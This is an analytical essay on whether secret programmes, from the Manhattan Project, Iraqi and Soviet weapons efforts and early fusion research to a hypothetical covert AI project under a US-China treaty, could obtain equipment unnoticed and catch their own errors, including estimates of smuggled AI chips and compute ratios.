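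Few of the workers who filled these orders knew what they were for. The project could buy on this scale in secret because most of its suppliers were in its own country, and the wartime government controlled scarce materials and asked newspapers not to write about the work. A country with less industry has to order from abroad, where the sellers' governments may wonder about the purpose. Early in 1943, Soviet officials in Washington asked to buy uranium compounds. Groves allowed small shipments, partly because refusing would have revealed how important uranium was.

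### Iraq's foreign purchases

After Israel bombed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret. It had oil money and trained scientists but little specialised industry, so it bought machine tools, metals, electronics and expert advice abroad, much of it in Western Europe. Some of these purchases exposed the programme. In March 1990, British and American customs officers at Heathrow airport stopped a shipment of electrical parts that they believed were for nuclear weapons.

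Foreign governments still badly underestimated the programme. International inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War found that it employed thousands of people and that Western intelligence had missed its largest effort to enrich uranium. That effort depended less on specialised imports than the others did. Outsiders had learned much more from Iraq's orders about the work that needed foreign suppliers than about the work Iraq could do alone.

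Supplier records proved more useful after the war. Inspectors could ask companies and their governments what the companies had sold to Iraq, then compare the answers with Iraq's declarations. If an item was missing, Iraq had to produce it or explain where it had gone.

This method exposed Iraq's biological programme, which Iraq had described as a little defensive research. Inspectors learned that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, most of it in 1988, although its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons.

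Iraq's admission took four years, even though the inspectors had powers that few countries would accept unless they had lost a war. In 1996 the UN Security Council began requiring other countries to report sales of relevant goods to Iraq, so that inspectors would no longer have to reconstruct those sales afterwards.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that served a European uranium-enrichment company. He took home copied designs and a good knowledge of which European firms made the parts, and Pakistan ordered from many of them. These purchases exposed Pakistan's nuclear programme in 1978, when a British member of parliament asked ministers about electrical equipment that a factory in Britain had sold to Pakistan. Britain tightened its export rules, but the programme continued, and Pakistan tested nuclear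 weapons in 1998.

Khan later became a supplier himself. From the late 1980s he and a group of engineers and businessmen sold enrichment equipment and designs to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya had the least industry of the three and tried to buy what amounted to a complete plant.

A customer that buys everything from one network is exposed if anyone infiltrates it. American and British intelligence had been infiltrating Khan's network for years. In October 2003 the authorities diverted a ship carrying equipment to Libya. Libya was already negotiating with both governments, and it gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The material Libya handed over also helped inspectors question Iran, which had been buying from the network since 1987.

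Dependence on suppliers made discovery likely in all these cases, but discovery often took a decade or more. That would be far too slow to catch an AI project that needed only two or three years.

### Why so few firms can make AI chips

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but do not manufacture them. A factory prints the design onto silicon in dozens of layers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the most advanced printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light and cost well over $100 million each. A leading factory costs around $20 billion, and its staff need years of practice before most of the chips work. Another plant then joins each chip to stacks of very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from three companies.

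Scott Alexander's essay *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) names TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as the chip manufacturers that matter. Even the American government could not quickly do without Taiwan. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) points out that most manufacturing and packaging of AI chips happens there, and that moving that work to the United States would take years.

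China has tried harder than any other country to escape this dependence. The most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, and according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), the United States has by default refused licences to export the best ones to China since 2022. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes how Huawei, China's leading designer, had stockpiled memory and unfinished chips and had relied on TSMC's production. The same paper quotes the head of DeepSeek, who said that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on chip shipments.

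As of 2025, Chinese developers had trained only two of 22 notable models on Chinese chips, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the American think tank CNAS. China has since drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres that would use at least 80% domestic technology. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* warns that local chip production could hold the plan back.

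A hidden project could fall back on older chips, but it would need more of them and more electricity, which would make it easier to notice.

### Chips smuggled to China

American export rules give outsiders a reason to count chips that buyers would rather not declare. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of the rules by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

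Epoch made two estimates. For the first, it listed indictments and press reports of chips leaving legitimate suppliers, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each seemed to handle, which gave about 700,000. Some of the same chips probably appear in the evidence for both, so the rough agreement is weaker support than it seems.

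The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much of the trade investigators have found. The alleged cases come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If 150,000 of those reached China and investigators had found a quarter of the trade, which is Epoch's central guess, the total would be 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if they had found a tenth, and about 190,000 if they had found 80%.

Earlier estimates were just as uncertain. Researchers at CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI used part of their method and estimated 169,000 chips for that year and 280,000 for 2025. The smuggled computing power rose more steeply, about threefold, because more of the 2025 chips were new and powerful.

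Supplier records matter here as they did in Iraq. One importer had bought at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, worth $4.6 billion or more, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the importer's sites. The gap does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch says it is possible that none did. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) investigated the ownership of a $4.6 billion importer already under US scrutiny and concluded that restricted chips were still reaching China in September 2026.

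The estimates are a fair test of how well outsiders can count chips. Their range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, more than twice the size of the hidden project that one prominent scenario assumes. However, none of this amounts to a hidden AI project. Selling the chips is legal inside China, and reporters found many buyers, who typically ordered a few hundred or a few thousand at a time. These buyers wanted to get around American rules and may not have wanted to hide their research.

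### The hidden project in *AI 2040*

That scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They make AI research public, jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing chips to data centres that both can inspect. Superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The group recommends the plan without predicting that governments will adopt it, but tries to predict what would follow if they did.

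Either country might cheat, so a supplement to the scenario estimates how much computing power China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, assuming that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides do their work competently.

The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median at publication was about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance of detection. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two governments could trace 98.5% of chips, which would leave 3 million untraced. That is close to the top of the range, so it is roughly the worst case. The hidden project in one branch of the story has 500,000, a sixth as many as in that case.

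About half of the 200 million would be working on AI research and development. That is 100 million units of open research against half a million hidden ones, or 200 to 1. To express the gap in years, assume that computing power for research had been growing 2.5-fold a year. Then

2.5^*n* = 200, so *n* ≈ 5.8,

and open research passed the hidden project's level almost six years earlier, in early 2023. The answer is not very sensitive to the growth rate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, which would make the gap six and a half years.

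Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, gives another measure of the handicap in *Plan A*, a list of open questions. The group's best guess is that a project with a tenth of the computing power would take six times as long to go through an intelligence explosion. The last column below applies that factor to each further tenfold cut.

| Hidden computing power (H100-equivalents) | Share of world total | Open research to hidden project | Years since open research passed this level | Times slower |
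|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 500 to 1 | 6.8 | 126 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 to 1 | 5.8 | 62 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 to 1 | 4.6 | 26 |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 33 to 1 | 3.8 | 15 |

If 100 million units could complete an explosion in three months, 500,000 would take about 15 years. This fits the scenario's conclusion, as Alexander reports it, that a hidden project would need more than a decade. But Larsen gives an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 for how many times slower progress would be with a tenth of the units. For a 200-fold cut, that range becomes 18 to 120, so the explosion could take anywhere from four and a half to 30 years.

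The comparison also measures the hidden project against all open research combined. A single company with a fifth of the research chips would have only 40 times as many chips as the hidden project. If that company needed three months, the hidden project would need a little over four years. Larsen says many people on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and they remain substantially uncertain.

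### Better algorithms

The ratios cover chips but not algorithms, which could matter more. A hidden project can read about a better training method as soon as someone publishes it, but it cannot copy chips. This is why Plan A lets the world's computing power grow while governments hold back progress in algorithms.

If researchers nevertheless find a method that is a hundred times as efficient, the hidden project's 500,000 units could do what 50 million did before. Open projects could use the same method and stay 200 times ahead, unless the treaty stopped them. If the treaty holds open AI at a fixed level, the hidden project only has to pass that level to get ahead.

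Nobody knows how few chips a covert project would need. By one common but very uncertain estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly what one H100 can do. If algorithms ever became as efficient as the brain, a few thousand chips could matter a great deal.

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter thought that such a discovery was likely and that somebody would publish it. They wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may tell one another, much as governments have restricted work on nuclear weapons and military radar. Another participant replied that officials in Washington and Beijing would still learn of the discovery, and each government could run the new system in secret. Limits on publication could therefore keep a dangerous method from small groups, but they would do little to stop the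 two governments best able to hide chips from using it.

A third commenter attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to methods that depend on scale. If that is right, a small project would gain much less from reading the literature than the hundredfold example suggests. The 90% figure is one person's estimate, and researchers would need to measure the actual share.

Cutting the supply of chips also has a drawback, because it could make hidden chips more useful. Some commenters preferred a plan that would destroy many existing chips and dismantle the chip industry, which one of them thought would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A but might give a real one if few other chips existed. In that case, by 2040 the hidden project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times better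 and be a few years from automating AI research.

### Which hidden data centres could be found

To verify a limit on AI, inspectors must check what known data centres are doing and establish that no large unknown ones exist. Plan A helps with the second task because it brings together chip makers' records and gives each country access to the other's sites. Without such a deal, outsiders depend on satellite images, public records, company disclosures and spies.

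Very large sites are hard to miss. Half a million H100s would draw about 650 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized power station produces. But if efficiency keeps rising 1.6-fold a year, chips made four years later would need only about 100 megawatts to provide the same computing power. Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, warns that its public mapping can miss data centres below about that size, and that many small ones could add up to significant computing power. By 2029, the scenario's hidden project might be near the limit of what Epoch could find from open sources. Intelligence agencies can see more, although they missed much of Iraq's programme.

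Spies might be better than satellites at finding a covert project. One commenter on the scenario put the chance that espionage would uncover one at over 70%. One author thought somebody would very likely detect a project with 500,000 units, but had more confidence in the methods they expect by 2040, which include reliable lie detectors. Nobody has tested these judgements against a real hidden AI project.

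A hidden project also becomes harder to conceal the longer it runs. The commenter who gave the 70% figure understood that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a four-year project might never need replacements, but a 15-year project would have to replace its chips at least twice, from a supply that both governments were by then auditing. Each purchase would be another chance for someone to notice the project.

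### Projects that can buy openly

A closed project avoids most of these difficulties. By the end of 2025, one American company, xAI, had openly acquired about as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China in chips.

Suppliers have some power over a company running a closed project because they can refuse its next order, or a government can require them to, as the United States has done with exports to China. This limits how fast the project can add chips, but the project can still use the ones it already has, which might be enough for a software intelligence explosion.

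The same problem affects Plan A. Larsen cites Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan's growing stock of chips is "dry tinder". Governments would keep these chips out of the most dangerous research, but their owners could quickly redirect them if the deal collapsed. On the scenario's figures, the declared chips would outnumber the hidden ones by hundreds to one, so a government that openly abandoned the deal could be more dangerous than one that had cheated from the start.

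A government could also run its own closed project. In November 2024 the USCC, a congressional commission, recommended in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a site with 7.4 gigawatts of power, enough for about 5.7 million H100s. It estimates that the generating equipment would cost about $8 billion and that the government could use emergency powers to move its orders to the front of the queue. For some time, the supply of chips would limit such a project more than the supply of electricity.

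China's public targets are similar in scale. According to OODA Loop's *China targets fourfold boost in AI computing capacity by 2030*, the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops (9,800 billion billion operations a second) of AI computing capacity by 2030. If the ministry is counting operations at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, that is about 10 million H100-equivalents. A state with that much declared capacity would have less reason to risk hiding half a million units, unless a treaty restricted how it could use the declared capacity.

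Even a government with money and legal powers can run short of chips. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, describes a secret American funding package to get chips and data centres for intelligence agencies, including the NSA and the CIA. The shortage had forced them to rely on models from Anthropic, which the government had officially blacklisted as a security threat. The press learned of the package despite its secrecy. At the prices in the largest smuggling case on Epoch's list, $9 billion would buy about 500,000 H100-equivalents, the same number as the hidden project has in *AI 2040*.

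## Testing and the correction of errors inside secret programs

A secret project that has read the literature and bought its equipment must still check its own results. Critics of secret research expect it to do this badly because nobody outside can point out its mistakes. Most biological weapons programmes checked their results badly, but the nuclear programmes did much better. Fusion energy research comes closest to an experiment on this question, because its researchers worked in secret for several years and then compared results.

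### What five biological weapons programmes achieved

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* gives the duration, cost and outcome of five programmes. The yearly averages below come from dividing her totals.

| Programme | Duration | Cost | Average per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | $580 million | Working weapons of older kinds, but only exploratory work on the new generation it wanted |
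| United States | 27 years | $700 million | $26 million | A small arsenal that fell short of military requirements |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Over $16 million in those years | Ineffective weapons |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Over $2.5 million | Means of assassination, but no weapon of war |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group | 6 years | About $10 million | $1.7 million | Failure at every stage |

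Other specialists agree on how long the Soviet programme lasted. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, describes an effort of more than 60 years, and Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates it from about 1928 to its official end in 1992.

The cost is much less certain. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, reports that Mikhail Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar five-year plan for the programme in 1987. That is $200 million a year, about a third of the average in the table. The plan may have covered only new work, and Soviet prices are hard to convert into dollars, so $35 billion is only a rough estimate.

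The table is also a poor sample, because it includes only four of the 23 states that had, probably had or possibly had a biological weapons programme over the past century. Most of the 23 programmes were small and unsophisticated, and many soon ended. A programme that received little money and ended after a few years does not show that secret research fails.

Whether the larger programmes failed depends on how success is defined. In the discussion by Eden and colleagues, the political scientist Jacques Hymans complained that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never clearly defines success. She replied that a programme succeeds when it has a working weapon able to cause mass casualties. By that standard, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded and the other three did not.

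She criticises the Soviet programme for achieving so little for its size. She judges that by the 1960s it was about level with the American one, despite a 20-year head start (14 years, counting from 1928 to 1942). The government then expanded it enormously, but in its last two decades the programme produced none of the new weapons it was meant to create.

The programme also had most to hide during those two decades, because the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. But its goals also grew more ambitious then, so one cannot blame the poor results on concealment alone.

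### Why mistakes went unreported

The Soviet programme recruited from the country's best universities and told its recruits not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories, a rule that Smithson says they found odd. Managers told staff at one clearance level that the work was purely defensive, and only staff at the next level learned that this was untrue. Few people knew everything that was going on even in their own institute. Someone who does not know what a result is for can check the measurement but can hardly judge whether it answers the right question.

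Zilinskas notes that even senior managers in the programme's civilian branch lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at the top. They could not warn the leadership about scientific mistakes in plans they had never seen.

The reports that did reach the top were often unreliable. Staff in the Soviet programme faked results, in keeping with a wider Soviet habit of falsifying production records to meet unrealistic five-year targets. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that staff in the Iraqi programme and in Aum Shinrikyo also invented or altered results because their superiors punished failure severely. Eden and colleagues cite research on nuclear programmes in Iraq and Libya, where frightened scientists and officials gave their dictators unrealistic timetables.

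Objecting was dangerous in the Soviet programme. The KGB, the state security service, watched the staff constantly, and the state controlled the press and the courts. Many scientists disliked the work but felt unable to leave. In Iraq, the regime replaced many of the programme's qualified scientists with loyal members of the ruling party, which left fewer people who could recognise a mistake.

Hymans suggested that the Soviet programme achieved more than Iraq's partly because it was so large and fragmented that its scientists could escape some of Moscow's interference. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the scientists were far from autonomous. She agreed that some directors had protected good work, but said that fragmentation kept their advances from spreading to other institutes. Both points could be true, but separate teams are useful critics only if they can see each other's results.

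Freedom from political interference was not enough either. South Africa's military and political leaders left their programme almost entirely to its director, who, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, used that freedom for personal gain. A South African court acquitted the director of fraud and other charges in 2002. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, whose findings SABC has put online, recommended that any covert military activity need approval from both the defence minister and a minister with an unrelated portfolio, and that the spending be audited normally. A government could adopt both measures without publishing any secrets, but auditors can find missing money more easily than scientific errors.

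Scientists in the American programme did not work under terror, but they did not have a free hand either. About a dozen agencies shared control of the programme and disagreed about its purpose. It also had nobody like General Groves of the Manhattan Project, who could explain the scientists' needs to political leaders and keep the money coming. Its projects therefore kept starting and stopping, which is a serious problem in work that depends on long trial and error.

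### Other explanations for the poor results

The task may simply have been too hard. Carus writes that "microorganisms are less tractable than atoms" and that the scientific problems were in many ways far greater than those of building a nuclear weapon. This helps explain why even the two richest programmes fell short of their aims. The difficulty also makes good organisation more important, because people who expect many failures need to be able to report them.

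Lack of effort explains some cases. The Manhattan Project spent roughly $500 million a year, about twenty times the average for the American biological programme. In South Africa, the commission's findings on SABC record repeated statements that the country never intended to develop an offensive capacity. The people involved had an obvious reason to say so, but Hymans points out that the programme succeeded at its main assigned task, supplying assassins.

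Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls the group's programme the most extensive non-state programme discovered so far, and concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the group. But most of the programme's staff were novices, so the case provides little evidence of how secrecy affects experts.

The Soviet results may also have been better than they look. All the programme's documents from the period remain classified, according to Zilinskas, and the officers who ran it have spoken only to deny that it existed or was offensive. Carus finds it "hard to believe" that such a huge programme had such limited military capabilities. Smithson, who has interviewed more than a hundred of its scientists, credits them with much more progress in the programme's last two decades than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does. Both rely heavily on the memories of former staff, who may exaggerate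 or play down what they achieved.

If Smithson is right, the table rates the largest programme too low, and a hidden project with frightened, compartmentalised staff can still make considerable progress. Scientists at an AI company have less to fear than Soviet or Iraqi staff did, because they can resign and find other work. They may still be compartmentalised and work for managers who want good news.

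### How the Manhattan Project made room for critics

Groves wanted strict compartmentalisation throughout the Manhattan Project, but Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, persuaded him to relax the rules there. From 1943 the laboratory held a weekly colloquium where scientists heard about each other's problems and could suggest solutions. Groves disliked it as a security risk but tolerated it. In the discussion by Eden and colleagues, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery praises Oppenheimer more as a manager than as a scientist, because he kept bureaucracy to a minimum and got separate parts of the project to work together.

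The laboratory also brought in people who had not made its early decisions. In 1943 Groves appointed a committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review the research plan. The committee approved the physics and pressed for much more engineering. Its members did not answer to Oppenheimer, but they did answer to Groves, so this was not outside validation in the strict sense. A team of British scientists began to arrive at the end of the year.

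Seniority could still silence people, so even a project with many brilliant scientists may have few who will contradict the most famous of them. The physicist Richard Feynman, then in his twenties, recalled that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked to see him privately before a meeting with the laboratory's leaders, because Feynman was the only one willing to tell Bohr when an idea was crazy.

The most important correction came in 1944, when measurements showed that the laboratory's planned plutonium bomb would not work. A small group had been studying an alternative since 1943, although several senior colleagues doubted it. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around the alternative within weeks. He could do this because the bad news reached him quickly and the laboratory had already let the group work on an unpopular idea.

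Feynman also described a group of young technicians whom the army had assigned to run calculating machines at Los Alamos without telling them what the numbers were for. They completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer obtained permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, they completed nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. They worked at night and invented better procedures themselves. Feynman had recently taken charge of the group, so some of the improvement may have come from new leadership.

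At the uranium plants in Tennessee, where compartmentalisation was much stricter, workers were storing material in a way that could have caused a fatal accident. Nobody had told them enough about it to recognise the danger. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the problem when he visited from Los Alamos, which then sent Feynman to explain it, and the plant changed its procedures. Segrè had clearance and belonged to the same project, but he came from another part of it and knew something the plant's staff did not.

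### What a decisive test can settle

Even with all this criticism, the scientists at Los Alamos disagreed widely about how powerful their bomb would be. Before the first test, on 16 July 1945, they bet on the size of the explosion. Guesses ran from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and Oppenheimer chose 300 tons. The result was about 20,000 tons. The test settled the disagreement in seconds, and a failure would have been too obvious for any manager to report as a success.

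The biological programmes also ran tests, but living things vary, so a single result was much harder to interpret. False reporting makes an ambiguous test even less useful. Suppose half of a programme's designs work, and a trial passes 90% of the good designs and 40% of the bad ones. A design that passes then has a 69% chance of being good. If staff also report half of all failures as passes, that chance falls to 58%. It was 50% before the trial, so the leaders have learned very little.

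A nuclear test could still surprise its designers badly. By 1954 the United States had been testing nuclear weapons for almost nine years and had two competing design laboratories, having opened Livermore in 1952 partly as a rival to Los Alamos. On 1 March 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in a test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos had predicted an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tons, because the designers had overlooked a nuclear reaction that added greatly to its power.

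Radioactive fallout spread over inhabited islands, and American authorities evacuated more than 200 Marshall Islanders two to three days later. The fallout also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of its crew developed radiation sickness, and one died that September.

The designers erred in both directions. In April, Livermore tested a device in the same series that produced 110,000 tons instead of the expected yield of about 1 million. Within six weeks, the country's two laboratories had underestimated one explosion by a factor of two and a half and overestimated another by a factor of nine.

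It is hard to know whether outside scientists would have prevented the Bravo accident. A nuclear physicist elsewhere might have asked about the reaction that the designers missed, but would have needed to know that it mattered to the secret design. Wider review would also have had to happen before the test. The test corrected the prediction very effectively, but by then the fallout was in the air. This is a serious weakness of relying on tests when what is being tested can do great harm.

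Outsiders did correct the public account. American officials had at first described Bravo as a routine test. Japanese scientists analysed radioactive ash from the boat and shared their findings abroad, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat used those findings to show that the bomb had produced far more contamination than official statements suggested. The American government had much better data than Rotblat, so he probably taught its weapons designers little, but he gave people outside the program a way to judge what the designers were doing.

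### Fusion research before 1958

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. To use it for power, physicists must heat a gas to many millions of degrees and keep it away from the walls of its container, usually with magnetic fields. A reactor could also have produced material for weapons, which is one reason governments kept the early research secret.

In March 1951 President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born scientist working in a secret laboratory on an island in Patagonia, had achieved controlled fusion. It was the best-known early claim of its kind, and it was false. Few of Richter's colleagues were able to challenge him, and Perón wanted to believe him. In September 1952 Perón sent a committee of Argentine scientists and officials to inspect the work. One of them, the physicist José Antonio Balseiro, brought his own radiation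 detectors, which registered nothing unusual while Richter demonstrated his apparatus. These simple, independent measurements led Perón to close the project within weeks, after Richter had worked on the island for about three years.

The national programmes in Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were much more competent. They also learned that a burst of neutrons was not reliable evidence of success. Fusion in their experiments should produce neutrons, but an unstable gas can also produce them when the gas as a whole is far too cool, because it accelerates a few nuclei to high speed and these collide with others. American and Soviet teams each discovered this independently, in secret.

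In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, surprised his hosts at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, by lecturing on Soviet fusion research. He described the misleading neutrons and warned against taking them as proof of fusion. The British scientists received this outside warning almost two years before they made the same mistake in public.

### ZETA and the Geneva conference

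Harwell's large fusion machine, ZETA, began operating in August 1957 and produced neutrons within weeks. On 25 January 1958 the British team published its results in *Nature*. John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas, and newspapers celebrated a British triumph.

A group at Harwell led by the physicist Basil Rose then measured the neutrons' energies in different directions. If the whole gas had been hot enough for fusion, its nuclei would have been moving equally in every direction, and the neutrons would have had the same range of energies whichever way they travelled. Rose's group found that neutrons travelling one way along the machine's electric current had more energy than those travelling the other way. This meant that a stream of accelerated nuclei had produced most of the neutrons. Harwell withdrew the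 claim in May, less than four months after announcing it.

The decisive measurement in the ZETA case came from inside Harwell, although people often use the case as an example of openness correcting an error. Rose worked for the same organisation as the ZETA team but was not part of it. Outsiders gave reasons for doubt. In the same issue of *Nature* as the ZETA results, the Princeton physicist Lyman Spitzer noted that the gas seemed to have heated faster than known processes could explain. In Moscow, Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet fusion research, dismissed the claim as soon as he read it. Publication also gave Harwell a strong reason to resolve the question quickly. Rose's group might well have found the mistake without publication or outside criticism, as the American and Soviet teams had found theirs, but Harwell's leaders would have been freer to ignore it.

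Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union lifted most of the secrecy that September, at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Scientists who had worked apart for years found that they had built similar machines and struggled with the same instabilities. Martin Kruskal in the United States and Vitaly Shafranov in the Soviet Union had derived the same limit on the current such a gas can carry before it becomes unstable. None of the programmes had a large lead, and each had spent money and years on work that another had already done.

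Over the next decade, fusion researchers published their work openly and met regularly, but most machines still lost heat much faster than the theorists had hoped. Openness prevented some duplication and exposed bad results sooner, but the physics was still hard. Secret biological programmes may also have failed partly because the science was hard, and not only because they were secret.

### The British team in Moscow

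In August 1968 Artsimovich reported results from a Soviet tokamak, a machine that holds gas in a ring with strong magnetic fields. He said that the electrons in the gas had reached about 10 million degrees and that the gas kept its heat far longer than in other machines. Many Western physicists doubted him. The Soviet team had inferred the temperature from magnetic measurements, and a small number of very fast electrons could have distorted the result, much as a few fast nuclei had misled the ZETA team.

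Artsimovich invited British scientists to check the Soviet temperature measurements. Culham, Britain's fusion laboratory, had developed a way to measure temperature with a laser. When laser light bounces off moving electrons, its colour shifts slightly, and the hotter the electrons are, the wider the spread of colours. The spread gives the temperature directly, and a few unusually fast electrons barely affect it. A small team took about five tons of equipment to Moscow and worked on the tokamak for several months in 1969. They confirmed the Soviet temperatures and published the results in *Nature* that November, with a Soviet scientist as co-author.

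The visitors had an instrument that the Soviet team lacked, knew how to use it, and had no stake in the tokamak's success. Physicists elsewhere believed them at once. Princeton converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak by May 1970, and laboratories in several other countries soon built their own.

The Soviet scientists were already right about the tokamak's temperature when outsiders came to check it. The check gave them more confidence in their measurements, but it changed their competitors' plans much more than their own. If they had kept the tokamak secret, they would have had to settle the doubts about its temperature themselves, perhaps by spending years developing a laser method. Meanwhile, their competitors would have continued with less promising machines, and the Soviet lead would probably have grown.

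## Which AI results a project can check for itself

The Soviet tokamak team needed visitors with a laser because its own instruments could not measure the gas's temperature conclusively. Whether an AI project would need similar help depends on how people in a field tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Kind of check | Example | What a project needs to do it alone | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
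| By computer | A formal proof, or the factors of a large number | Computers and public software | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| By measured performance | A cheaper way to train a model | Chips, and tests that its AI systems cannot influence | Abilities and faults that the tests do not cover |
| By experiment | A new drug or material | A laboratory, materials and time | Errors in equipment or assumptions that the whole team shares |
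| By human judgement | Whether a question matters, or an explanation is any good | Capable people who are willing to disagree | Blind spots that the judges share |

Most fields check results in more than one way. A mathematician may have a program confirm a theorem and then ask colleagues whether it is important.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers*). The same model had produced September's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. That result took 10,000 AI agents (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*), but nearly every October paper came from one prompt to one agent. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimated that the average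 result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. With so many failures, even a careful reviewer can let through a lot of false proofs. If a model solved 370 of 4,000 problems and produced a wrong but plausible proof for each of the others, a reviewer who accepted one bad proof in a hundred would pass about 36 of them, nearly a tenth of all the accepted proofs. At one in twenty, the reviewer would pass about 180, or a third of the accepted proofs. OpenAI's model presumably produced no proof for many problems, which would have made the reviewers' task easier.

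Formal proofs almost remove this difficulty, because a program such as Lean is not affected by fatigue or by how plausible an argument sounds. OpenAI's repository included formal proofs for about 42% of its main results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the share as about a third, perhaps because it counted differently. Most of the results therefore rested on less certain checks. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

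Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three in less than 24 hours. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected statements in another 14 papers.

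It is unclear who found the sign error. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians, but that does not mean they found it. The dates suggest that publication may have helped. One of the three papers, on a special case of the Hodge conjecture, was dated 18 September, so the mistake or a result that relied on it had been inside the company for 18 days, but it lasted less than a day in public. Still, an employee or the model could have found the error during a last round of checks.

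The proof checker Lean would have caught the error without outside help, because the wrong sign invalidates a step that it checks. The faulty argument therefore cannot have had a complete formal proof.

Three withdrawals and 14 revisions amount to about 2% of the manuscripts, which is a low rate for work at this level. But this is a minimum, since it covers only the first few days. Constantin reports that one mathematician who had worked on Navier-Stokes doubted that OpenAI had properly checked all the results.

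Outside reviewers could not quickly settle that doubt. One specialist reviewing a manuscript a week would need almost 14 years to get through 722 manuscripts. A closed project that publishes its results also depends on outsiders being willing to read them, and they may refuse. 金融界 reports that a campaign group of professional mathematicians called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, reposted the statement.

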